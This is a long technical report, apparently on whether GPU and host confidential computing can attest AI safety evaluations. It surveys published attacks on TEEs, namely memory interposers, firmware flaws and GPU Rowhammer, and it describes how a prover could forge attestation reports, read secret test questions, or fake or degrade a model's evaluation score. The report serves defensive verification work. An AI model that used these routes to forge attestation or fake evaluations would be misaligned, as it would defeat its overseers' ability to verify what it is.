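The driver and the GSP open an encrypted session using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. They agree on a secret by Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which keeps the secret from anyone listening, and derive 44 keys from that secret. Six keys protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 are for the eight copy engines that move data in and out of the GPU, with separate keys for each direction and for different levels of software privilege.

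The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The sender encrypts the data with AES-GCM, which also attaches a tag to reveal tampering. Both sides count the messages, so the check fails if an attacker resends an old message.

The data ends up in the compute protected region, which occupies most of the GPU's memory. A firewall blocks the host from this region. The GPU's calculating units can't reach any other memory while they work there, and the copy engines encrypt whatever they move out. NVIDIA also disables the hardware debugging port and restricts the server's remote-management controller to basic health information about the card. The weights are in plaintext inside the region because the GPU has to calculate with them.

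### The host processor

GPU-CC cannot work without a TEE on the host's main processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur require an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, AMD's family of technologies for encrypting virtual machines. For AMD, they recommend SEV-SNP, which protects against attacks on the integrity of memory. A verifier should treat SEV-SNP as a requirement on AMD processors, because the integrity of the evaluation is at stake.

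The CVM holds the model, the test questions and the evaluation code before any of them reach the GPU. It also runs the driver, holds the session keys and has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the CVM effectively undermines the integrity of GPU-CC. The whole evaluation is therefore no more secure than the Intel or AMD processor the CVM runs on, and attackers who extract keys through the host's memory don't need to break the GPU.

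### Taking apart a closed system

Gu and colleagues could not see inside the GPU, so they observed what passed in and out of it. NVIDIA has released the source code of its kernel-level drivers, and the team modified them to record which processor handled each operation. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, is mostly closed-source, so the team replaced libraries it uses with altered versions and logged the calls. They checked their reconstruction against NVIDIA's patents.

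Their server had two 84-core AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. Confidential mode for several GPUs was not available on it, so they gave each CVM a single GPU. They tested two CVMs, which ran different versions of Linux and drivers from NVIDIA's 550 and 570 series.

One experiment measured how much of the GPU's registers the host can still see in confidential mode. Registers are small storage locations that report the GPU's status or change its settings. The team read the entire 16-megabyte window through which the host reaches them, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads.

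| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides most of what the host could see before. NVIDIA has not published what the 1,042 locations that are still visible do, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain them. Some exposure is necessary, since the host still has to manage the GPU. The experiment tested only reads, so it doesn't show which registers a hostile host could write to. A zero is ambiguous, because it may come from a protected register or from an address that maps to nothing.

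The team then examined the six paths by which data travels between the CVM and the GPU.

| Data path | How the team examined it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Intercepted the commands, decoded 1,588 types and inspected the shared memory | The contents are encrypted, but the headers and queue positions are not. A hostile host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
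| Memory transfers through the GSP | Timed 4,394 transfers | The contents are protected, but 4,096-byte transfers take noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, which could reveal their size |
| Reports of memory faults | Ran a program that caused faults on purpose | The contents are protected. The host can see when a new fault arrives, which the team rates as low risk |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves data between processor and GPU automatically | Rebuilt the sequence of operations from two modified drivers | The main queues are protected. Pointers and completion signals in SEC2's set-up channel are exposed, though signatures should block altered commands |
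| Memory scrubbing, which erases data after use | Traced the calls that sign erase commands | The commands are signed but readable, and a hostile host could tamper with the signals that report completion |
| CUDA operations | Logged calls to an encryption library | Unknown, because the software is closed |

Most of these findings concern privacy. An operator who learns the size of a transfer may infer something about the workload, but that doesn't change the score. The exposed queue positions and completion signals matter more to a verifier, because tampering with them could affect what the GPU does. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity. They did not use it to change a model's answers or forge a report, so the study doesn't show that an evaluation has been compromised, but the weaknesses deserve further adversarial testing.

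The team was least able to examine the most important path, the CUDA operations that carry the weights, the program code and the inputs to each calculation. An evaluation's integrity depends heavily on how this traffic is protected. The team saw CUDA fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which suggests that it encrypts the traffic, but they describe their account of how it does so as reasoned speculation.

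They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. They recommended encrypting the exposed metadata and hiding the timing of command handling, either by making it constant or by adding random noise. Older drivers signed erase commands with a key that had another use. Newer drivers have two keys reserved for memory scrubbing, though the team saw no use for one of them. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so its completion signals go out unprotected. The team couldn't find out why SEC2 has this limitation.

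The team couldn't inspect the GPU's closed firmware or observe the handover between the GSP and SEC2, and they didn't test Intel hosts, groups of GPUs or physical attacks on the chip. The study is the most detailed public account of how GPU-CC works, but a verifier could not use it to certify the parts that the team couldn't reach.

### Links that H100 leaves unencrypted

The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA does not encrypt it, reasoning that common physical tools such as interposers can't reach memory inside the package. The firewall still keeps the host's software out. The remaining danger is that someone opens the package or finds a way to disturb the memory from within the GPU. The CVM computes the model's hash before the weights reach the HBM, so changes made afterwards would not appear in the report.

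Larger models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. In Protected PCIe, Hopper's mode for eight GPUs, attestation covers the GPUs and the switches between them, but NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could compromise the data. It adds that equipment for decoding the traffic may be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. That would slow a small team, but a state could build the equipment or recruit someone who had worked on the design.

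Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys while it runs. NVIDIA warns that someone with physical or administrator access could collect encrypted traffic and try to break the encryption. Users who want new keys have to shut down the CVM and start another.

### What Blackwell changes

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in dedicated hardware, at close to full speed. The feature reached users later than the announcements suggest. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, a confidential VM could use only one. In a later forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that eight B200 GPUs worked with full NVLink encryption under the 590 driver. A verifier should therefore record the driver and firmware versions as well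 as the chip's name.

The sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100 encrypts both HBM and NVLink, although its authors could not test the chip in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says in its introduction that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but its list of the boundaries that the B200 encrypts includes only transfers to and from the host, the command channel and NVLink.

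NVIDIA's release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but they make no such statement about the B200. NVIDIA may consider the B200's HBM sufficiently protected because it sits inside the chip package, where it is harder to tap than external memory. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, a verifier should assume that HBM on the B200 is unencrypted.

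Blackwell can also work without the bounce buffer. With trusted I/O, the CVM admits an attested GPU to its private memory, and the hardware encrypts the link between them. This should reduce the chance that programmers leave something unprotected, as happened with the exposed metadata on the H100. Trusted I/O needs support from the host processor, the GPU and the software. Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for driver 590 that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only bounce buffers. The first Linux support for encrypting the link arrived in February 2026.

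Performance is no longer much of an argument against using these protections. Asad and Grunseid compared identical runs on B200 GPUs with confidential computing on and off. With it on, a well-configured 229-billion-parameter model ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13% of its speed, and poorly configured software lost 30% to 40%. They assumed the protections work and measured only the slowdown, so their results aren't evidence that the protections do work.

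NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing across a whole rack, which NVIDIA describes as a single protected domain of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. The larger domain leaves fewer links exposed, but NVIDIA supplies both the GPU and the host processor. In an evaluation on an H100, the two signed reports at least come from different companies.

### Accelerators from other companies

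Findings about the H100 don't carry over to other makers' chips. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's Hopper system as the only accelerator TEE entering the market on a large scale. AMD's server processors have a trusted I/O technology, SEV-TIO, but the attached device needs matching support, so SEV-TIO alone doesn't establish what an AMD GPU can attest. The Nitro Enclaves prototype and the Gemini evaluation did not use Amazon's or Google's own AI chips, so they provide no evidence about those chips. Academics have proposed TEE designs for neural processing units (NPUs), the class of chip that includes Huawei's Ascend. LITE, a GPU design described in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), goes further than the H100 in some respects and keeps data encrypted in the GPU's memory and caches. However, a proposed design provides little evidence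 about a product on sale. Each vendor's accelerator would need its own trace, from the fused key to the certificate authority.

### The cryptography underneath

Every link so far assumes that the underlying cryptography is secure. The H100's identity rests on an elliptic-curve key pair, a common kind in which anyone can see the public key but nobody should be able to work out the secret one. Someone who worked out a GPU's secret attestation key could forge that GPU's reports. The provisioning authority's key would let them pass off nonexistent GPUs as real, and the key that signs firmware would let them make the chip accept code that NVIDIA never wrote.

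A weak hash function could let altered software match the expected measurement. A broken key exchange could expose the session keys to someone recording the traffic. A break in AES would expose the data directly and might let an attacker alter it.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in their joint statement of 5 December 2026 that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards (designed to withstand quantum computers) published by NIST, the US standards agency. They haven't named the affected schemes and have restricted access to the details.

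Public information therefore doesn't show whether the weaknesses affect the H100's signatures. The companies urge a faster move to post-quantum standards because those rest on different mathematics. Elliptic-curve signatures are among the older methods that this move would replace. It would be wrong to report that anyone has broken them, but also imprudent to assume that they are safe for the lifetime of a treaty.

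The evidence on AES is more reassuring. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. The attack does not affect any production system, including GPU-CC, which uses full AES.

Replacing a signature scheme is harder in a chip than in a web browser. For example, a driver update can't change a key that NVIDIA has fused into an H100. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the US National Security Agency wants operators to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The agency also tells operators to plan for replacing hardware where necessary.

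A broken scheme would also cast doubt on old reports, since a forger could backdate a newly signed report. *Attestable Audits* proposes publishing each report in a tamper-evident log when it is made. The log would show that the report existed before the scheme was known to be broken, but it couldn't rule out forgery by someone who had found the weakness earlier and kept it secret.

### The components and who controls them

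The table assumes that the prover owns the server.

| Component | Who controls it | Can outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Device Identity Key | NVIDIA, during manufacture | No; they see only its certificate |
| Attestation key | The GPU derives it at start-up | No; they can only check its signatures |
| Permanent start-up code and security circuits | NVIDIA | No public specification |
| External security chip, on some boards | Microchip makes it | Gu and colleagues did not examine it |
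| FSP, GSP and SEC2 firmware | NVIDIA writes and signs it | Only by watching its behaviour from outside |
| Kernel-level GPU drivers | NVIDIA writes them; whoever builds the CVM installs them | Yes, the source code is public |
| CUDA runtime and user-level driver | NVIDIA | Only through their calls to other software |
| Encrypted session | The driver and the GSP | The driver's side, but not the GPU's |
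| Protected memory region and firewall | NVIDIA's hardware and firmware | Partly; they can probe it, but many register functions are secret |
| On-package memory | The prover has physical possession | Only with laboratory work that may destroy the chip |
| NVLink connections and switches | NVIDIA designs them; the prover has physical possession | With difficulty, because the technology is proprietary |
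| Host processor's TEE | Intel or AMD | Partly |
| CVM software, including the evaluation code | The developer and auditor | Yes, if they share the source and the build is reproducible |
| Certificate authority, revocation service and expected hashes | NVIDIA | They can check the published output, but not who can use the signing keys |
| Signature, hash and encryption methods | Standards bodies define them; vendors choose among them | Yes, though some recently discovered weaknesses are secret |

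## Checking the host: attacks on server memory

A GPU's report can be genuine while the evaluation attached to it is fake, because the confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the host processor supplies the hashes, the score and the link between the GPU and the work. A prover who can forge the CVM's report can fill in any score and attach a report from a real GPU that did not run the evaluation.

Researchers forged reports from both Intel and AMD hosts during 2025 and 2026. The cheapest attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt main memory.

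### Why encrypted memory still leaks

The processor encrypts whatever a CVM writes to memory, so someone tapping the wires sees only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data. On current Intel and AMD servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. The same value gives different ciphertext at different addresses, because the address is an input to the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defense against physical attacks on TEEs, calls deterministic encryption a major root cause of the recent attacks.

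For example, suppose a program grades a safety test and writes each grade to the same address. The only possible grades are refused, partly complied, complied and no answer. The ciphertexts below are shortened to two characters.

| Question | Grade | Deterministic encryption | Randomised encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused | 9C | 9C |
| 2 | Refused | 9C | 3F |
| 3 | Complied | E7 | A0 |
| 4 | Refused | 9C | 71 |
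| 5 | No answer | 2B | 5D |

With deterministic encryption, an observer can see that questions 1, 2 and 4 received the same grade because their ciphertexts are identical. If the program starts with a few practice questions whose grades are public, the observer can match each ciphertext to a grade and then read the remaining grades without the encryption key. Randomised encryption mixes in a new value at every write, so the ciphertexts don't repeat and the observer can't match them to grades.

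Real processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and each block has too many possible values for anyone to list. The matching therefore works only where software stores one of a few likely values, which Intel calls low-entropy data. Signing software can create such data because it often processes a secret key in small pieces, each with only a few possible values. An attacker who reads enough of these pieces can recover the key.

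Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from changing memory. Suppose the grading program keeps a running total of dangerous answers, which just rose from 6 to 7. An integrity check would store a short tag, computed with a secret key, beside the encrypted total. If someone altered the ciphertext, the tag would no longer match. But the old ciphertext for 6 still matches its old tag, so an attacker who restores both removes a dangerous answer from the score. To prevent this, the processor has to ensure that it reads the latest version of the data, a property called freshness or replay protection.

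Intel's first SGX chips, made for personal computers, had these protections. According to a poster on the TEE.fail attack by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel dropped them from its server chips so that encrypted memory could grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Checking freshness takes time and storage, because the processor has to protect a version number for every block of memory as well as the block itself. The old 512 megabytes would have been too little for AI anyway, since even the compressed 8-billion-parameter model in the *Attestable Audits* prototype needs about 4 gigabytes.

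Newer Intel servers offer an optional integrity check, but neither Intel's nor AMD's server design provides freshness. In a doctoral thesis on these designs, Luca Wilke showed that an observer could learn about the data by watching the ciphertext change.

### Battering RAM and WireTap on DDR4 servers

In autumn 2025, two teams published interposer-based attacks on servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory types now common in data centres.

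Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that KU Leuven says cost under 50 euros. It broke the integrity and freshness of memory protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP by silently redirecting protected addresses to the wrong place in memory. According to Intel, the attackers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will, which put attestation keys at risk. Intel and AMD's fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack from the same group, didn't stop Battering RAM because they look for misdirected addresses while the machine starts, and the new device behaved normally until start-up had finished.

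WireTap, developed by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used an interposer that only read memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the team recovered an SGX attestation key, so the attack broke confidentiality. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, adds that the attack took less than 45 minutes and that the forged attestation reports passed Intel's verification library. The team used one forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

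Intel described both attacks as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4. Newer servers might still have been safe, since their DDR5 memory is faster and harder to tap.

### TEE.fail on DDR5 servers

Four weeks after WireTap, most of the same researchers ruled out that possibility with TEE.fail, which used a listening device on DDR5 servers, again for under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. It comes from a 2020 paper by Lee, Jung and colleagues, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, whose attack recovered only patterns of memory access.

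The team attacked a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 processor, with different results. On the Intel machine, they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which is used to certify the machine's attestation keys. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's service rated it "UpToDate", the best status available. With that key, the team could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without using a TEE. This is possible because both kinds of report depend on one small Intel program, which handles its key in ordinary encrypted memory. Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

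On the AMD machine, the team recovered signing keys that belonged to software inside a CVM. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The machine had ciphertext hiding enabled, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer reads the wires directly, without going through the hypervisor. In an evaluation on an AMD host, this attack would threaten the CVM's secrets, such as the key that protects the auditor's questions, more directly than the signature on the report.

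### Passing NVIDIA's checks without a TEE

The most important result for AI evaluations came from a test of two applications built on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Using the broken Intel attestation, Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without TEE protection.

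The team didn't need any secret from the GPU, because the verifier relied on the Intel report to establish which computer the GPU belonged to. The attack could work even if NVIDIA's key, certificates and firmware measurements were all valid.

The same result would let a prover cheat at almost every step of the protocol in *Attestable Audits*. The prover starts an ordinary server, generates an encryption key, and signs a forged report stating that the key belongs to a TEE running the approved software. The verifier's random number doesn't prevent this, because the prover can sign a fresh report whenever the verifier asks. The forged report passes the auditor's check, so the auditor encrypts its unpublished questions to a key that the prover holds, and the prover can read them. The prover could then run a better-behaved model, or no model, and sign a second report that binds the expected hashes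 to a score of 12%, which the public log would preserve just as it would a true report.

Chuang and colleagues combined a forged host report with a borrowed GPU report, and their attack worked on deployed services. They did not fake a safety evaluation, but doing so would require the same two components. An evaluation that relies on a TDX host in the prover's possession therefore provides little evidence about which model ran, however secure the GPU is.

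### DDRop and the stronger integrity mode

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that Intel's optional integrity mode for TDX hosts doesn't prevent forged reports. The attack uses an interposer that costs $159 in parts, works at full DDR5 speed, and takes minutes to install. The interposer drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data as though it were current, which is a failure of freshness.

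On TDX, the team started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. TDX then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. This worked in both the default mode and the stronger integrity mode. In the default mode, they could also read another virtual machine's memory and then restore the original data, so the victim saw no sign of tampering. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited.

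DDRop also gets around a register of approved machines, because the key never leaves the processor and the false report comes from the right machine with the right certificate. To detect the attack, the verifier would have to find the interposer.

### Testing the vendors' reply

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD responded to DDRop as they had to earlier interposer attacks, saying that it falls outside their threat models because it needs physical access. Intel also told the TEE.fail team that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors, so even a vendor that accepted responsibility would have no patch to offer.

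AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needed physical access and might have let someone run their own code on the processor's security chip. AMD classed the attack as out of scope but still released firmware mitigations in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. A verifier could reasonably ask vendors to mitigate out-of-scope attacks more often.

The vendors' position is reasonable when a developer rents servers from an independent company that guards them. The developer may control the software, but it can't attach anything to the memory. The guards need to be good, though, because WireTap took under 45 minutes and DDRop needs only one brief visit.

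The guarding also has to start before the server arrives. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by the authorities as ways to install their device. Compelled access is awkward for a treaty because a commercial data centre that is independent of the AI developer may still have to give access to its own government, which may be the party under inspection.

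The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks leaves the verifier unprotected when the prover controls access to the hardware, because the operator is the suspected attacker. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) objects more broadly that secure enclaves are meant precisely to withstand physical access. This is unfair to the vendors' technical documents, which openly exclude such attacks, but it matches what many customers believe they are buying. Chuang and colleagues found deployments explicitly meant to avoid trusting the operator, running on hardware whose makers assume the operator is trustworthy. A developer that uses such hardware to attest evaluations in its own data centre makes the same mistake.

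After TEE.fail, some blockchain projects began to check where a processor is, or to accept only listed processors known to be in secure buildings. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to tie a CVM to a known data centre. These measures restore the condition that the vendors' position depends on, but somebody other than the prover must still control the building.

### Attacks that need only software

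Guarding a server well doesn't stop an attacker who already runs its software. The vendors accept that such attacks are within the scope of what their protections should stop, and a long series of them has succeeded against AMD's SEV-SNP.

Three attacks targeted SEV-SNP's start-up, when AMD's security processor fills in the Reverse Map Table. This table records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. If an attacker can corrupt the table or stop the processor from filling it in, the isolation between the host and the CVM fails.

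In October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack called RMPocalypse. AMD, in an account carried by the server maker MiTAC Computing, attributes it to a timing flaw that could cause a CVM to lose memory integrity. ETH Zurich researchers disclosed another attack, Fabricked, in April 2026. It succeeded every time, gave the host full access to a CVM's memory, and let a malicious software image pass as a trusted one, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

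In November 2026, the same university's Mior attack produced similar results through a separate flaw. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack read and wrote a CVM's memory in all 1,000 attempts on the one Zen 5 processor tested, even with ciphertext hiding on. Mior needs control of the hypervisor, the server's start-up firmware and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. A prover that owns an AI server controls all three. The attack's own page, *Mior* (2026), describes it as software-only and confirms that a malicious hypervisor can forge valid attestation reports.

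Fabricked and Mior would defeat an evaluation without stealing a key, because AMD's own security processor signs the false measurement. The prover could replace the grading code with a program that prints an agreed score, and the verifier would still see the approved hash.

Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center discovered StackWarp, the stack-pointer flaw that AMD treated as in scope. It lets a malicious host run its own code inside a CVM that is already running, without altering the launch measurement. A report made at launch would still be accurate about what loaded but would not show the change. AMD rated the flaw medium severity, at 4.6 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), but that score understates the problem for a verifier who needs the right code to run from start to finish.

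*SKYFALL*, a paper by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, describes how privileged software can recover data left behind in the processor's cache. The attack reads data rather than changing it, so it threatens the secrecy of the auditor's questions and the developer's weights more than the integrity of the score. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test CVM, but they had altered that CVM to pause at the right moment. In a real attack, the host would need a further technique to pause it there.

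*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the most troubling software attack for a verifier. On AMD's EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processors, the attacker takes over the security processor and then extracts the root seed from which AMD derives a different attestation key for each firmware version. Someone who has the seed can calculate the key for a version the machine isn't running and sign a report that the machine is fully patched. Requiring up-to-date firmware on such a processor therefore no longer protects the verifier, because the evidence of the update may be forged.

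The published software attacks on Intel's TDX that *Proof of Cloud* cites have been less severe. One of these, TDXploit (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), presents ways to step through a protected virtual machine and watch its use of the cache, which can leak secrets but doesn't by itself forge a report. TDX may be stronger against hostile software, or researchers may have spent less time on it. Some of the same people worked on all three attacks on AMD's start-up process, so the number of those attacks partly reflects one group's interests.

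Choosing a different processor doesn't solve the problem, because researchers have forged TDX reports with cheap interposers and SEV-SNP reports with software. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware. A prover would then have to forge both kinds of report, which is more work, but researchers have demonstrated both forgeries.

The way a verifier connects to an attested machine can also be attacked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for secure websites. An attacker can divert a connection so that the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The researchers examined seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none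 prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's private AI system for WhatsApp, among others. In an evaluation, an auditor could send its questions to an attacker's machine even after checking the correct one.

### What updates can and can't repair

AMD has issued or scheduled fixes for the main software attacks.

| Attack | Processors | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | EPYC processors with SEV-SNP | Mitigations released by October 2025 |
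| StackWarp | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Shown on Zen 5; AMD also lists updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Platform firmware in November and December 2025 |
| Skyfall | EPYC server processors | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware scheduled for November |
| Mior | Shown on Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware scheduled for December |

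Customers get the platform firmware from their server's manufacturer, so a fix may reach a particular machine some time after AMD finishes it. A verifier can check for some of these updates remotely. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, the bulletin on Fabricked, lists the minimum version number that a patched machine's attestation report should show, and the verifier should reject anything lower.

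Reports signed before a fix remain a problem. The ETH Zurich team told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, the fixes arrived in November and December, and the attack became public in April 2026. A report that an EPYC server signed in October 2025 may have passed every check then available, but nobody can now use it to rule out that attack. Mior also worked on firmware from before the Fabricked fix, so an attacker had at least two separate ways to forge a report from the same server.

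No update fixes the memory encryption, and no server processor announced in 2026 has been shown to fix the flaw. According to *TEE Anchor*, waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026. The paper notes that the older SGX design resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption at every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

AMD did announce tamper-resistant hardware in November 2026, but for a different product, new versions of its Versal chips for defence systems and networking equipment. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that a sensor layer covers the back of the chip, monitors for physical attacks, and stops the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. The layer protects the chip,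 whereas Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop target the connection between the processor and separate memory modules.

These teams did not attack NVIDIA's Vera processor, the host in its newest racks. Before relying on it, a verifier should ask NVIDIA whether its memory encryption varies with every write, whether it checks integrity and freshness, and whether any attestation key ever passes through memory outside the chip.

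## Checking the accelerator: attacks on GPU memory and drivers

An attested evaluation can be compromised even if the host is secure, because the attestation report won't show changes made to the model's weights after the host copies them to the GPU. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers published five attacks that alter data in the memory of NVIDIA workstation and desktop graphics cards without physical access. Nobody has shown the same result on an H100 or B200, but the five teams tested very few chips of that kind.

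### How Rowhammer changes data

All five attacks use Rowhammer, a weakness of ordinary memory chips. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. To read a cell, the chip activates its whole row, which makes cells in nearby rows leak a little charge. This is normally harmless because the chip refreshes every row many times a second. But if a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip. The program never writes to the row that changes, so the access controls on that row don't stop it.

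Memory makers have a defence called Target Row Refresh. The chip detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers respond by also activating many decoy rows, so that the chip fails to detect the ones that matter.

The decoys use up activations, which limits the attack. On NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card, one bank of memory allows at most about 500,000 activations between refreshes. Spread evenly over 24 rows, that is about 20,800 per row. This exceeds the roughly 12,300 needed to flip the weakest cells that researchers later measured on an A6000. A simple single-threaded program reaches only a fifth of the maximum rate, or about 4,200 activations per row, which is too few.

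### GPUHammer: damaging the model

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), of the University of Toronto, reached the higher rate in *GPUHammer* by running many threads in parallel. They attacked an A6000, which has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards. The eight bit flips they found, across four memory banks, were the first found on a discrete graphics card.

Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with five bits for the exponent, and flipping the top one changes a weight of 0.5 to 32,768.

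Crude damage to a model could help a prover who wants it to score badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. However, the model would probably fail easy questions too, so an auditor could detect the damage by including easy questions in the test. An attack that suppressed only the dangerous capability would be more useful to the prover, but GPUHammer did not attempt this.

The team told NVIDIA about the problem on 15 January 2025. NVIDIA recommended system-level error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the memory can detect and repair a small number of flips. The attacked card had ECC turned off. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell.

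On GDDR6 cards, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%, so some owners leave it off.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

Three more attacks, made public in April 2026, targeted page tables, which translate the memory addresses a program uses into physical locations and so keep programs out of each other's data. If a flipped bit makes one of a program's addresses lead to a page table, the program can rewrite the translations in that table and reach any memory on the GPU.

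In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues first measured how common the weakness is by testing 25 cards with ECC off. Sixteen of the 17 A6000s, from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, produced bit flips, but none of the eight cards from the newer Ada generation did. On one A6000, GPUHammer's code found 11 flips in four banks, and GDDRHammer's method found 379.

The 16 vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so a prover with thousands of GPUs could test them in private and choose the most vulnerable for the evaluation. Once the team had found a suitable flip, their program took an average of 63 seconds to gain access to all of the GPU's and the host's memory.

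*GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) obtained similar access by corrupting a page directory, one level above the page tables. The paper reports more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and an attack that gained root access (full administrative control) on the host.

GDDRHammer and GeForge can reach main memory only if the host's IOMMU is off. An IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may use. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings.

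The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gained root access on a host even with the IOMMU enabled, again using an A6000 with ECC off. NVIDIA's driver shares some memory with the GPU and trusted certain values that the GPU wrote there. After taking over the GPU's memory, the attackers supplied false values that made the driver overwrite its own data.

The driver flaw doesn't depend on the type of GPU memory. The team confirmed it across driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They also tested it with simulated bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, neither of which had produced real bit flips. Any other method of taking over a GPU might therefore let an attacker take over the host through the same flaw. The team told NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

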